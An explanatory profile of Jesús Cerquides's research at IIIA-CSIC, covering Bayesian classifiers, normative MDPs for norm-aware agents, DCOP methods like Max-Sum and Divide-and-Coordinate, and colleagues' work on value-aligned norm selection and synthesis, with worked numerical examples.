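# Jesús Cerquides, value-aligned decision making and norm synthesis

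## Who Jesús Cerquides is and what he has published

Jesús Cerquides works on machine learning and optimisation at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA), a centre of the Spanish National Research Council (CSIC) in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. Several of his colleagues there work on value-aligned decision making and norm synthesis. Value-aligned decision making is the study of how software can make decisions that serve the moral values of the people they affect. Norm synthesis is the computation of rules of conduct for a society of people, programs or both. Only one of Cerquides's own papers has norms in its title, a 2016 article on artificial agents that take rules into account when they plan.

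Cerquides's earlier posts include assistant professorships at the University of Barcelona and Pablo de Olavide University, according to the profile *Jesus Cerquides* by the Barcelona School of Economics (BSE). He was also chief technology officer and a board member at the software company Intelligent Software Components (iSOCO), and an associate director at the bank UBS. His stated research interests are probabilistic and causal machine learning, multi-agent systems (in which several programs, or programs and people, interact) and "democratic and AI enhanced citizen science" (research that members of the public help to carry out). He is an associate editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The member page *Jesus Cerquides* at ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, instead lists quantum computing, foundation models, healthcare, social good, and technology, media and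 democracy as his subjects.

### From classifiers to citizen science

His publications range widely, which helps explain the two lists. The entry *Jesús Cerquides* in dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed 137 items in March 2025: 37 journal articles, 87 conference papers, 12 preprints and a dataset. The earliest item is from 1997. Some of the preprints are versions of the papers, so there are slightly fewer separate works.

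Cerquides's first papers, written with Ramón López de Mántaras, deal with the groundwork of machine learning, such as dividing a continuous quantity like age into ranges that a program can use. From 1999 to 2005 Cerquides worked a great deal on Bayesian classifiers, programs that assign a case to a class by computing the probability of each class from the case's attributes. The simplest kind, naive Bayes, treats the attributes as independent once the class is known, so the score of a class c is P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c). The independence assumption is often false. For example, weight and blood pressure are correlated even among patients with the same diagnosis. A tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier (TAN) lets each attribute depend on the class and on at most one other attribute, so a factor P(xᵢ | c) can become P(xᵢ | c, xⱼ). *TAN Classifiers Based on Decomposable Distributions*,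 which Cerquides and López de Mántaras published in *Machine Learning* in 2005, concerns a family of probability distributions over such models that keeps Bayesian learning computationally feasible.

Auctions were his other main subject in the 2000s. He wrote with Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar and others about negotiation software for industrial purchasing, and then about auctions in which a bidder can offer a bundle of goods or offer to turn some goods into others, as a factory does with parts. The hard part is working out which combination of bids should win.

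Around 2009 Cerquides shifted his focus to distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs), in which agents each set some variables and seek the joint assignment with the highest total utility. His papers on multi-agent optimisation from these years apply it to drones, rescue teams, electricity trading and ridesharing.

His more recent work is largely applied. In medicine, it covers embryo selection, drug dosing and the calibration of models that estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. In citizen science, several papers cover how volunteers and software can together sort and locate social media images after a disaster. Some papers fall outside these areas, such as one from 2024 on encoding logic problems for quantum annealers, a type of quantum computer.

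Cerquides wrote the 2016 article on norms, *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes*, with Moser Silva Fagundes, Sascha Ossowski and Pablo Noriega. Explaining how it differs from his colleagues' work requires a few terms.

### Norms, values and a town's traffic rules

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action in given circumstances, often backed by a sanction. For example, a town council might require drivers near a school to stay below 30 km/h on school days or pay a €100 fine. The town's norm system is the set of all norms in force there. A moral value is a principle about what is good, such as safety or freedom of movement, by which people judge actions and outcomes. A value system is a set of moral values together with their relative importance to a person or a society. Value alignment is the degree to which a system's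 behaviour, or the norms that govern it, serves a given value system.

One way to write down a value system is to give each value a weight. Suppose the 30 km/h limit scores +0.6 for safety and −0.4 for freedom of movement, on a scale from −1 to 1. A parent who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and freedom 0.3 gets 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30, and supports the limit. A delivery driver with the opposite weights gets 0.18 − 0.28 = −0.10, and opposes it. They agree about what the limit does but disagree about how much each effect matters, so a figure for the limit's alignment is meaningless unless we know whose value system it refers to.

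*Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) gives a formal account of where these scores come from. It starts from a world (S, A, T), where S is a set of states, A a set of actions and T the transitions from one state to the next. A set of norms N modifies the transitions and may create new states, resulting in a "normative world" with transitions T_N. In the paper's example, payday raises a worker's money from M to M plus the full salary in a world without taxes, but only to M plus 0.8 times the salary under a 20% income tax. How well a norm aligns with a value depends on whether the new transitions lead to states that are preferable according to that value. The paper also defines relative alignment between two norms, where a positive number means the first aligns better with the value than the second.

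This definition scores a norm entirely by its consequences. That seems reasonable for a speed limit, since people mostly care about the accidents it prevents and the time it adds to their journeys, but less so for some other rules. Many people would object to a rule that let the police search only cars of one nationality, even if it led to fewer accidents, and the score can reflect their objection only if the description of the states includes the unequal treatment.

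### Which of the problems Cerquides has worked on

A driver who turns into the school street knows the speed limit and the fine, and has to decide how fast to go. An artificial agent that takes existing norms into account in this way when planning its actions is doing norm-aware decision making, which is the topic of the 2016 article.

The council must decide what the limit should be, or whether to have one. In the doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) observes that legislators may have ethics in mind when they make norms but seldom consider moral values explicitly. The thesis develops methods for norm selection, which means picking the available norms that best align with a society's values. Norm synthesis goes further by having a computer generate the norms or set their numerical parameters, such as the 30 in the speed limit. Montes and Sierra present a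 general method for this in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, and they state that it rests on a consequentialist view of values.

Both methods need a value system to aim at, and the parent and the delivery driver do not share one. Somebody has to combine their value systems before the council can act for both. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues study this problem, called value system aggregation, in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*. They treat aligning AI with many different individuals at once as a core problem for the field.

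Cerquides has published on only one of these problems, the driver's. His papers on distributed optimisation concern groups, but they don't address collective values. In a DCOP, the utilities are given as part of the problem, and the agents look for the best joint decision under those utilities. Deciding which moral values the utilities ought to reflect is not part of the problem.

Cerquides is easy to associate with the rest of this work because he has written so much with the people who did it. Rodríguez-Aguilar, his co-author on auctions and optimisation for about two decades, co-wrote the aggregation paper and co-advised Serramia Amoros's thesis with Maite López-Sánchez, who wrote with Cerquides on procurement and medical images in the 2000s. Filippo Bistaffa, who also co-wrote the aggregation paper, worked with him on ridesharing. Ossowski and Noriega, his co-authors on the 2016 article,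 have since turned to values. Ossowski wrote *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) with Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and a fourth researcher, and Noriega has written on value alignment with Enric Plaza.

Cerquides himself does not seem to have followed them. His dblp entry lists no title on moral values, and he is not an author of any of the 20 works dated 2025, 2026 or "in press" on IIIA-CSIC's publication page *Ethics*. There is no known interview, talk or signed letter in which he gives his own view on value alignment or the risks of AI.

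### The survey on safety-critical systems

Cerquides co-wrote an article on AI safety, though "safety" in it concerns machines whose failure can kill people. *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on using AI in such machines. Nuclear reactors, cars and aircraft are the standard examples of safety-critical systems, as in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Cerquides is the fifth of the article's ten authors, most of whom are from engineering institutes and companies. It went online in October 2023 and is in the 2024 volume of *ACM Computing Surveys*.

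The survey gives the common meaning of "AI safety", preventing AI from harming humanity, but defines the term more narrowly as techniques, processes and methods that aim to comply with the applicable safety standards. One such standard is IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial electronics and software, which grades safety functions from SIL1 to SIL4 by how reliable they must be. At SIL4, the highest grade, the probability of a dangerous failure must be around 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation, or one failure in about 114,000 years.

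Machine learning by default falls far short of the target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues point out that 99% accuracy counts as excellent for most AI. A classifier that accurate, making one decision a second, would be wrong about 36 times an hour. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the classifier would still be far from the target, and a developer also has to produce evidence that the system meets it.

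Engineers can get around the difficulty in two basic ways. They can use formal verification to prove mathematically that the system's outputs are safe for every possible input, or they can add a "safety bag", a separate monitor that checks each of the AI's outputs and blocks the unsafe ones. With a safety bag, safety depends on the monitor, so the AI component does not have to meet the standard itself. Railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes, has used AI in this way at SIL4. Driver-assistance systems often have neither protection. Their AI does not count as safety-critical under the standards because the human driver remains responsible and has to take over at short notice.

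AI can also help engineers at the design stage, for example by searching for a better design that they then verify formally. An error by the AI then wastes time but does not reach the finished machine. Before the survey, Cerquides had co-written a related paper in 2022, with Jon Pérez and others, on optimisation and formal verification for safety-critical software.

Both approaches work best in closed environments, where designers know the rules and constraints in advance. A self-driving car on a public road can meet an unlimited variety of situations, so nobody can write down every condition the proof or the monitor would have to cover. A monitor that raises too many false alarms may also create new hazards. In its conclusion, the survey suggests that the field may have obtained 80% of the results with the first 20% of the effort, and that full autonomy could look closer than it is.

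The survey discusses moral values in a short passage on "machine ethics", the decisions an autonomous machine has to make when every option puts somebody in deadly danger. It cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which millions of people from different countries gave 40 million answers to such dilemmas about a self-driving car. Their preferences varied with culture and economic conditions, and no universal ranking emerged. German ethical guidelines forbid decisions based on characteristics such as age or gender. The survey recommends that cars drive defensively enough to stay out of these situations. This advice is sensible and makes the dilemmas rarer, but it does not settle whose values should count when one occurs.

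In the survey, Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues see a need to translate traffic law from ordinary language into precise rules that engineers can build into a vehicle and check while it drives. Such rules would make it possible to hold autonomous vehicles legally accountable, and would give designers a formal requirement to test against. The researchers take the content of the law as the legislator wrote it.

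## Cerquides's work on norm-aware agents and joint decisions

The delivery driver approaching the school has to weigh a few minutes saved against a possible fine. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2016), which Cerquides co-wrote, models such choices by adding norms to the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of step-by-step choice. Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues (2012) had developed this framework, the normative MDP, without Cerquides, for software that has to decide whether to sign an electronic contract.

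### Norms inside a planning model

An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the driver, a state might record the car's position and the time, and the actions might be driving at 25 or 50 km/h. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, so it can account for a red light or a slow lorry. The reward R(s, a, s′) is what the driver gains or loses on that step. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state.

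To find the best policy, a program computes a value V(s) for each state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The program starts with V at zero in every state and applies the formula repeatedly until the values stop changing. The best action in each state is then the one that achieves the maximum.

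A normative MDP is an MDP with a set of norms and a detection function, which gives the probability that the authority notices a violation. *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement* (Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi, 2014) defines a norm by its type (obligation or prohibition), the states in which it applies, the target states among them, and a sanction. An agent violates a prohibition by being in a target state, and an obligation by being in any other state where the norm applies. The school rule is a prohibition that applies in the school street on school days, and its target states are those in which the car is going 30 km/h or more. A sanction can take away reward, as a fine does. It can also force the agent into another state, as when the police order a driver to pull over.

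Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski had shown in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (2010) how a planner can take such sanctions into account. They copy the MDP for each norm that the agent considers breaking, and change the copy to represent the agent's situation after it is caught. Every transition that follows a forbidden action splits in two. If T is the transition's original probability and P is the probability of detection, the agent moves to the copy with probability P × T and stays in the original with probability (1 − P) × T. For example, suppose speeding gets the driver through the lights nine times in ten, and the police notice one speeding car in five. The driver gets through unnoticed with probability 0.72 and gets through but is caught with probability 0.18. The remaining 0.10, for drivers stuck at the lights, splits into 0.08 unnoticed and 0.02 caught. The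 planner can solve the enlarged MDP by the usual method. For norms that the agent does not consider breaking, the researchers delete the forbidden actions from the model.

### When breaking a rule pays

Suppose speeding is worth 10 to the driver, the fine is 30, and nothing later depends on the choice. If the chance of detection is p, speeding has an expected value of 10 − 30p, so it is worthwhile whenever p is below one third. If a driver who gets caught also loses the 10, the expected value is 10(1 − p) − 30p and the threshold falls to a quarter.

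Later steps can greatly change the answer. Suppose that a caught driver also loses their licence for the next 20 working days, each worth 4. The total sanction is then 30 + 80 = 110, and speeding is worthwhile only if p is below about 9%. An impatient driver, who discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day, values the lost days at about 32 instead of 80, and will speed at any p up to about 16%. Later steps can also favour the violation. If the only sanction is the fine of 30, and arriving early wins a contract worth another 50, the driver will speed even when certain to be caught.

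In the 2016 article, Fagundes and colleagues compared norm-compliant and self-interested agents to measure how much agents lose by abiding by the norms. They ran both types in a simulated environment and varied the penalties and the chances of detection. In the one-step case, at a detection probability of 0.2, speeding gains a driver 4 on average, so a driver who obeys the limit gives up 4. At 0.5, speeding loses a driver 5 on average, so the self-interested driver obeys too, and the norm-compliant driver gives up nothing by complying.

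Enforcement also costs the authority money, and in a 2014 paper Fagundes and colleagues weighed this cost against the income from sanctions. They simulated eight lanes in which agents travel between entrances and exits. The agents cannot see one another, so each lane has an obligatory direction of travel. The researchers varied the detection probability from 1% to 13% in runs of a million time steps. With ten agents, the authority made a profit up to a detection probability of about 9%, and the profit peaked at 3%. But the researchers point out that at 3%, self-interested agents may break the rule so often that it no longer coordinates the traffic.

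These agents know the chance of getting caught, which real drivers usually don't. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, studied agents that have to estimate it. They used a 5 × 5 grid with one no-parking cell, where stopping brings a reward of 0.5 if it goes unnoticed and a penalty of 1 if it is detected. Eleven agents learned their policies under detection probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, then all moved to a grid where the probability was 0.5. Agents used to lax enforcement did worse than they expected because they were sanctioned. Agents used to strict enforcement had no such feedback, because an agent that never parks illegally can't learn how rarely violations are detected. The researchers suggest that an authority could exploit this by monitoring newcomers closely and relaxing later. This would save money by misleading the agents,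 and the model includes no penalty for doing so.

Normative MDPs also become large quickly. In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues object that putting all the norms into one model greatly increases the number of states. Ten norms that can each be active or inactive may multiply that number by 1,024, and each new norm means recalculating everything. Their robot planner instead computes a small MDP in advance for each combination of norms that can apply together, and switches between these MDPs as circumstances change. This cut computation significantly in their experiments. However, switching can trap the robot in a loop that it has to detect and break, and if all the norms interact, the planner ends up with the full model again.

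The self-interested driver obeys the speed limit only to avoid the fine. If the town stopped enforcing the limit, this driver would speed past the school, because the rewards don't include the children's safety. A norm-compliant agent would still slow down, but it would follow a cruel rule just as readily. A designer could add safety to the rewards, but would then have to decide how many minutes of delivery time a given risk to a child is worth, and the framework doesn't help with that decision. It is more useful for predicting how selfish agents would respond to a proposed rule. Montes and Sierra cite the 2016 article in their work on norm synthesis.

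### Three neighbours and a shared decision

A normative MDP describes the choices of one agent. Much more of Cerquides's work concerns distributed constraint optimisation problems (DCOPs), in which agents together seek the highest total utility. The agents set variables, each with a finite number of possible values. Each utility function assigns a number to every combination of values of a few variables, and at the start only the agents involved know that function.

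Vinyals, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Cerquides give an example with three agents in *Divide-and-Coordinate by Egalitarian Utilities*, retold here with neighbours. Ana, Ben and Clara each decide whether to put up a lamp. Each pair shares a path, which is worth 10 if at least one of the two has a lamp. A lamp costs Ana 5, Ben 10 and Clara 2. If all three put one up, the total is 30 − 17 = 13. If only Clara does, it is 20 − 2 = 18. The total is highest when Ana and Clara put up lamps, which light all three paths for 30 − 7 = 23.

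Three neighbours have eight combinations to check, but 100 would have about 10³⁰. DCOPs are NP-hard, which means no known efficient method solves all of them exactly. For large problems, researchers therefore mostly use approximate methods in which agents exchange messages with their neighbours.

### Max-Sum and decimation

Max-Sum, which Alessandro Farinelli and others introduced in 2008, is one of the main methods of this type. Its messages are small tables with one number for each possible choice. When each utility involves at most two agents, the message from agent y to agent x is

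m(x) = max over y of [u(x, y) + c(y) + messages to y from its other neighbours]

where u is the utility the two share and c is y's own. In words, y works out the best result available on its side of the network for each choice x might make.

Suppose first that Ana and Ben share no path. Ana's message to Clara is 5 if Clara has no lamp, because Ana would then put up her own (10 − 5), and 10 if Clara has one. Ben's message is 0 without Clara's lamp and 10 with it. Clara adds the two messages and subtracts the cost of her own lamp if she puts one up. This gives 5 without a lamp and 10 + 10 − 2 = 18 with one, so she puts one up, and 18 is the best possible total. Max-Sum always finds the optimum when the network has no cycles.

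With the path between Ana and Ben restored, the three neighbours form a cycle. What Ana tells Clara now influences what Clara tells Ben, and in turn what Ben tells Ana. Ana's own information comes back to her, and she counts it again as if it were new. Cerquides, Emonet and colleagues (2017) describe three possible outcomes in *Improving Max-Sum through Decimation to Solve Loopy Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*. In the good case, the agents settle on a solution at or near the optimum and the messages stop. Sometimes the choices settle but the messages keep changing slightly, and sometimes both keep cycling without settling.

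Their remedy is decimation, a technique from statistical physics. The agents run Max-Sum for a while, fix the value of one variable, simplify the problem accordingly and repeat until every variable has a value. If the neighbours first settle on giving Clara a lamp, both of her paths are lit whatever the others do. Only the path between Ana and Ben is left to decide, so the cycle is gone, and Max-Sum correctly gives the lamp to Ana. The risk is that a fixed value can never change. If the neighbours had started by giving Ben a lamp, they could not have done better than 18.

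The 2017 method, DeciMaxSum, lets a designer choose when to fix a variable, which variable to fix and what value to give it. For instance, the agents might fix a variable once the messages settle, or every few rounds. Cerquides and colleagues tested eleven combinations of these choices on Ising models, a benchmark from physics. These are grids of 100 to 400 two-valued variables, in which random weights push each variable to match or differ from its four neighbours. The best combination was to fix variables very quickly, starting with the most determined and giving each its highest-scoring value. This combination found better solutions than ordinary Max-Sum or an extension designed to cope with cycles, and it needed few messages.

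The evidence is fairly narrow, since all the reported results come from this one artificial benchmark. The winning rule is also unclear. The paper describes it as choosing the most determined variable, but its formula selects the variable with the highest entropy, which on the usual definition is the least determined. Anyone reproducing the result would have to find out which variable the program chose.

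An agent using an approximate method also needs to know how far its solution might be from the optimum. In *Worst-case bounds on the quality of max-product fixed-points*, Vinyals, Cerquides and colleagues (2010) proved guarantees on solution quality for max-product, the version of Max-Sum that multiplies where Max-Sum adds. The guarantees concern fixed points, where another round of messages would change nothing. One holds for every network, and others are tighter for particular shapes such as grids. If the cycles in a network are separate from one another and each has at least 20 variables, a fixed point achieves at least 90% of the optimum. Intuitively, information distorts the result less when it travels around a longer cycle before returning. The guarantees do not apply if the messages never settle, and the 90% figure does not cover the Ising grids, whose short cycles overlap.

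### What "egalitarian" means in Divide-and-Coordinate

Divide-and-Coordinate is another approach to DCOPs that produces a guarantee as it runs. The agents split the problem into one part each, dividing every shared utility equally. Ana's part has her own lamp cost and her two paths, now worth 5 each. Her part is worth most, 10, when Ben and Clara have lamps and she has none. Ben and Clara reason in the same way, so the values of the three parts add up to 30. No joint choice can beat 30, because each agent has picked the best outcome for their own part. If they had all picked the same joint choice, it would have been the optimum.

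They disagree, so they have to adjust their parts. Agents in an earlier version of the method told each other which choices they preferred, but in the egalitarian version they share how much each choice is worth. In Ana's part, the best result is 10 if she has no lamp and 5 if she has one. In Ben's part, it is 5 if Ana has no lamp and 10 if she has one. Each agent then shifts its own part towards its neighbours' figures, while the parts still add up to the original problem. After one round, the upper limit on the total falls from 30 to 25. A majority vote among the three solutions gives a lamp to Clara only, for a total of 18, so the neighbours know they have at least 18/25, or 72%, of the best possible total (the paper prints 75%).

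The utilities that become equal are different agents' figures for the same choice, such as Ana's lamp. The subtitle of a short version of the paper, Vinyals, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Cerquides's *Egalitarian Utilities Divide-and-Coordinate*, sums up the method well, "Stop arguing about decisions, let's share rewards!" Making these figures equal has nothing to do with fairness between people. At the optimum, Ana pays 5, Clara pays 2 and Ben pays nothing to walk along lit paths, and this would count as complete success for the algorithm. Egalitarian aggregation of values, which gives priority to whoever is worst off, is a separate idea.

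Sharing rewards did help. In tests with 100 agents, the egalitarian version beat the earlier one on every type of network, by 40–60% at first on the more structured networks and by about 10% after more rounds. Vinyals and colleagues also compared it with MGM-2 and MGM-3, algorithms that stop when no group of two or three agents, respectively, can improve the total by changing their choices together. It was usually 5–10% better than these, but MGM-3 overtook it on random networks in the long run. The larger difference was in the guarantees, shown here as the average share of the optimum that each algorithm could promise:

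| Network | Egalitarian Divide-and-Coordinate | MGM-2 | MGM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (a ring with some random links) | about 85% | about 15% | about 30% |
| Regular grid | about 70% | about 15% | about 20% |
| Random | about 55% | about 5% | about 10% |

The MGM solutions were nearly as good in practice, so their guarantees are low mostly because they assume the worst case and ignore the actual utilities. An advantage of these guarantees is that a designer can compute them before running anything.

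### Combining volunteers' reports

Cerquides's citizen-science work also combines many people's input into one answer, but here the people report facts. After a flood, rescuers want to know which of the many pictures on social media show real damage, and where it is. *A Citizen Science Approach for Analyzing Social Media With Crowdsourcing* describes tools for this. VisualCit filters the posts, the CS Project Builder gives volunteers pictures to assess, and Crowdnalysis analyses their answers. Project organisers can choose how to work out a consensus.

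The simplest way to combine volunteers' answers is a majority vote, which treats all volunteers as equally reliable. *Analyzing social media with crowdsourcing in Crowd4SDG* (2022), on a project that applies citizen science to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, also cites research on Bayesian models of annotation, which estimate how often each person is right. Suppose that two volunteers who are right 60% of the time think a picture shows a flooded street, and one who is right 95% of the time disagrees. A majority vote would label the picture a flood. If floods and non-floods are equally likely beforehand and the volunteers judge independently, the score for a flood is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 and the score against is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152, so the probability of a flood is about 11%. This is the naive Bayes formula from Cerquides's early work on classifiers, with volunteers in place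 of attributes.

Working out where a picture was taken is hard for both people and software. A 2024 method uses a classifier trained on data from disaster-management experts to pick out the pictures that are easy to locate. In a test with pictures from a crisis, it helped volunteers locate images faster and more precisely.

Whether a street was flooded and where a picture was taken are matters of fact, so experts can check the volunteers' answers. Some categories, such as "severe" damage, are vaguer, but a volunteer who keeps disagreeing with good evidence is probably making mistakes, and a model can reasonably give their answers less weight. But the council couldn't use past accuracy to decide whether the parent's or the delivery driver's priorities should count for less in setting the speed limit.

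## How his IIIA colleagues choose norms that serve moral values

Cerquides did not co-author his colleagues' papers on how to choose norms. Marc Serramia, Maite López-Sánchez and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar developed norm selection with several co-authors, and Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra developed norm synthesis. Manel Rodríguez-Soto and others instead redesign the rewards from which artificial agents learn.

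All three lines of work fit into the institute's programme on value-aware AI. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) defines this as AI that understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains behaviour in terms of it. Understanding includes learning what a value means to the people concerned. For example, researchers working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona are asking doctors to mark which of four bioethical principles a treatment promotes or demotes, so that a program can search for formulas that fit their answers. Choosing norms is part of abiding by values. Osman considers explanation underdeveloped.

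### Norm selection as a linear program

A council with hundreds of proposed norms can't enact them all, because some conflict, some overlap and most cost money. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) treat the choice as an optimisation problem. The council supplies the proposed norms, their costs and relations to each other, a budget and a ranking of moral values. It also scores each norm from −1 to 1 on how far it promotes or demotes each value.

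Suppose that three rules are on the table for the school street. Rule A bans cars and has a total value score of 6. Rule B admits cars at up to 30 km/h and scores 5, and rule C lets parents park for five minutes and scores 4. A is incompatible with both of the others. If x is 1 for a rule that the council enacts and 0 for one that it rejects, the problem is to

maximise 6x_A + 5x_B + 4x_C, subject to x_A + x_B ≤ 1 and x_A + x_C ≤ 1.

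A council that started with the highest-scoring rule would enact A and be stuck at 6. The best choice is B and C, with 9. This is a linear program, since the objective and the constraints only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers. (Strictly, it is an integer program, because a council can't enact half a rule.)

Other constraints have the same form. The program can select only one of two norms if they are interchangeable, such as showing an identity card and showing a passport, or if one is a special case of the other. It also can't select all the special cases of a general norm, and the total cost has to stay within the budget.

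A norm's value score is a weighted sum in which each value's weight is called its utility. A value's utility is the total utility of the values ranked immediately below it, plus a random number between 0 and 1 to prevent ties. If a society has no preference between privacy and transparency, which counts for more may therefore depend on the random numbers.

The full objective combines value support with two other aims, low cost and including as many of the proposed norms as possible. Each aim has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Somebody has to choose these weights too, and a low weight on value support would let a cheaper set of norms score higher than a better aligned one.

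Problems of this type are NP-hard, but a standard solver performed well. Serramia and colleagues ran it 27,000 times on randomly generated problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 norms. The hardest settings took about 1.6, 7 and 280 seconds respectively. Those runs gave moral values no weight. In a separate test with 5,000 norms, adding values with random links to the norms raised the median time from 199 to 227 seconds. For comparison, the French consultation site Parlement et Citoyens had gathered 1,411 proposals by November 2017. Solving time is therefore unlikely to prevent people from using the method. But because the norms were artificial, the tests don't show whether people would find its choices any good.

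### Rankings in place of scores

In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) use only a ranking of the values and a list of the values that each norm promotes. Officials need not say whether a passport check promotes safety by 0.6 or 0.7, which few could do. The three also argue that the 2018 method can favour the wrong value. In their example, an airport prefers free movement to safety, so free movement has a utility of 2 and safety has a utility of 1. One norm lets everybody cross the border freely. It is incompatible with the alternatives, which include a passport check, a security check and a customs form. Those three norms score 1 each, so together they beat the open border by 3 to 2.

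The 2020 method first ranks the norms by the values they promote. It then compares norm systems by how many top-ranked norms they contain, and lower ranks only break ties. Ranking every possible system would take far too long, since even the seven norms in the airport example can form 128 systems. Serramia and colleagues instead give each norm a weight one greater than the combined weight of all the lower-ranked norms, so the open border norm gets a weight of 7 and the six safety norms get 1 each. They prove that a linear program with these weights always finds a top-ranked system.

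The airport example is less damaging to the 2018 method than it looks, because it leaves out the harm that checks do to free movement. The 2018 method allows negative scores, so if each check demotes free movement as much as it promotes safety, each check scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the method chooses the open border. If each check demotes free movement by only 0.1, it scores 0.8, and three checks (2.4) beat the open border (2 at most), which could be a sensible trade-off. The 2020 method cannot yet represent demotion, and it would still choose the open border because it gives free movement absolute priority.

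Another drawback of counting norms is that the result could depend on whether the drafter wrote one long safety norm or several short ones. If the airport values safety and free movement equally, the 2020 method picks the three checks only because there are three of them.

### Where the scores come from

Montes and Sierra object that the 2018 method assumes the link between norms and values without justifying it. Serramia's group has since proposed a way to derive the scores from judgements about actions. For each value, somebody rates from −1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it. An obligation to perform the action scores half the difference between the two ratings. For example, if slowing down near a school rates 0.8 for safety and failing to slow down rates −0.6, an obligation to slow down scores 0.7. A prohibition on slowing down scores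 −0.7, and a permission gets a fraction of the obligation's score.

This makes the scores consistent with one another, but they still depend on the ratings. The group used ratings from the European Values Study, a large survey, to decide whether three countries should permit or prohibit divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The method recommended permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. It reproduces respondents' attitudes, and nothing in the calculation protects the couples who would lose out. A designer could rule out some prohibitions in advance, but that protection would come from the designer's own judgement.

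### Norm synthesis in a simulated tax society

Montes and Sierra derive a norm's score from its simulated consequences. They first set out their method in 2021 (Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*) and extended it the following year. The designer writes norms with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate, and a formula that grades any state of society from −1 to 1 for each value. A program then simulates the society many times under one setting of the numbers. The alignment of the norms N with a value v is the average grade of the final states:

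Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state)]

A search program looks for the numbers with the highest alignment.

Their example is a society of 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. At each step, agents pay a share of their wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5% and goes back to them. The agents are split into five wealth groups of 40, each with its own tax rate and share of the fund. Ten agents always try to evade the tax and pay a fine if the authority catches them. That makes twelve numbers to set: five tax rates, five shares of the fund, the chance of detection (at most 50%) and the size of the fine.

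Montes and Sierra score equality as 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same wealth. They score fairness as 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. If nothing changes from the starting state, equality is 0.34 and fairness is −0.59.

The search used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly blends the better ones. Here it kept 100 sets of norms and scored each on 500 simulated runs of ten steps. Montes and Sierra ran it for each value separately, for the two scores multiplied together, and for the lower of the two alignments:

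| Aim of the search | Tax rates, poorest to richest group (%) | Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group (%) | Chance of detection | Fine | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
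| Lower of the two | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45% | 85% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The program was set to stop once a candidate passed 0.9, so the first two rows are very good solutions but not necessarily the best.

The fairness norms take a lot from the upper groups, where undetected evaders end up, and give most of it to the middle. The poorest group gets only 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. But this group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least three quarters of the people sharing that 2% are honest taxpayers. Few people would call this fair, but the program maximised a formula that counts evaders in the poorest group and ignores everybody else there. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that the norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens. They leave the meaning of each value to the designer, who is supposed to inspect the results, revise the formulas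 and search again.

### What each norm contributes

Montes and Sierra offer two tools for this inspection. One is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to norms, the program adds them one at a time, records how much each raises the alignment, and averages each norm's results over every possible order.

For example, suppose detection alone raises fairness by 0.2, because caught evaders at least pay their tax. A fine without detection does nothing, and the two together raise fairness by 0.6. If detection comes first, it adds 0.2 and the fine adds 0.4. If the fine comes first, it adds 0 and detection adds 0.6. The averages are 0.4 for detection and 0.2 for the fine, which add up to 0.6.

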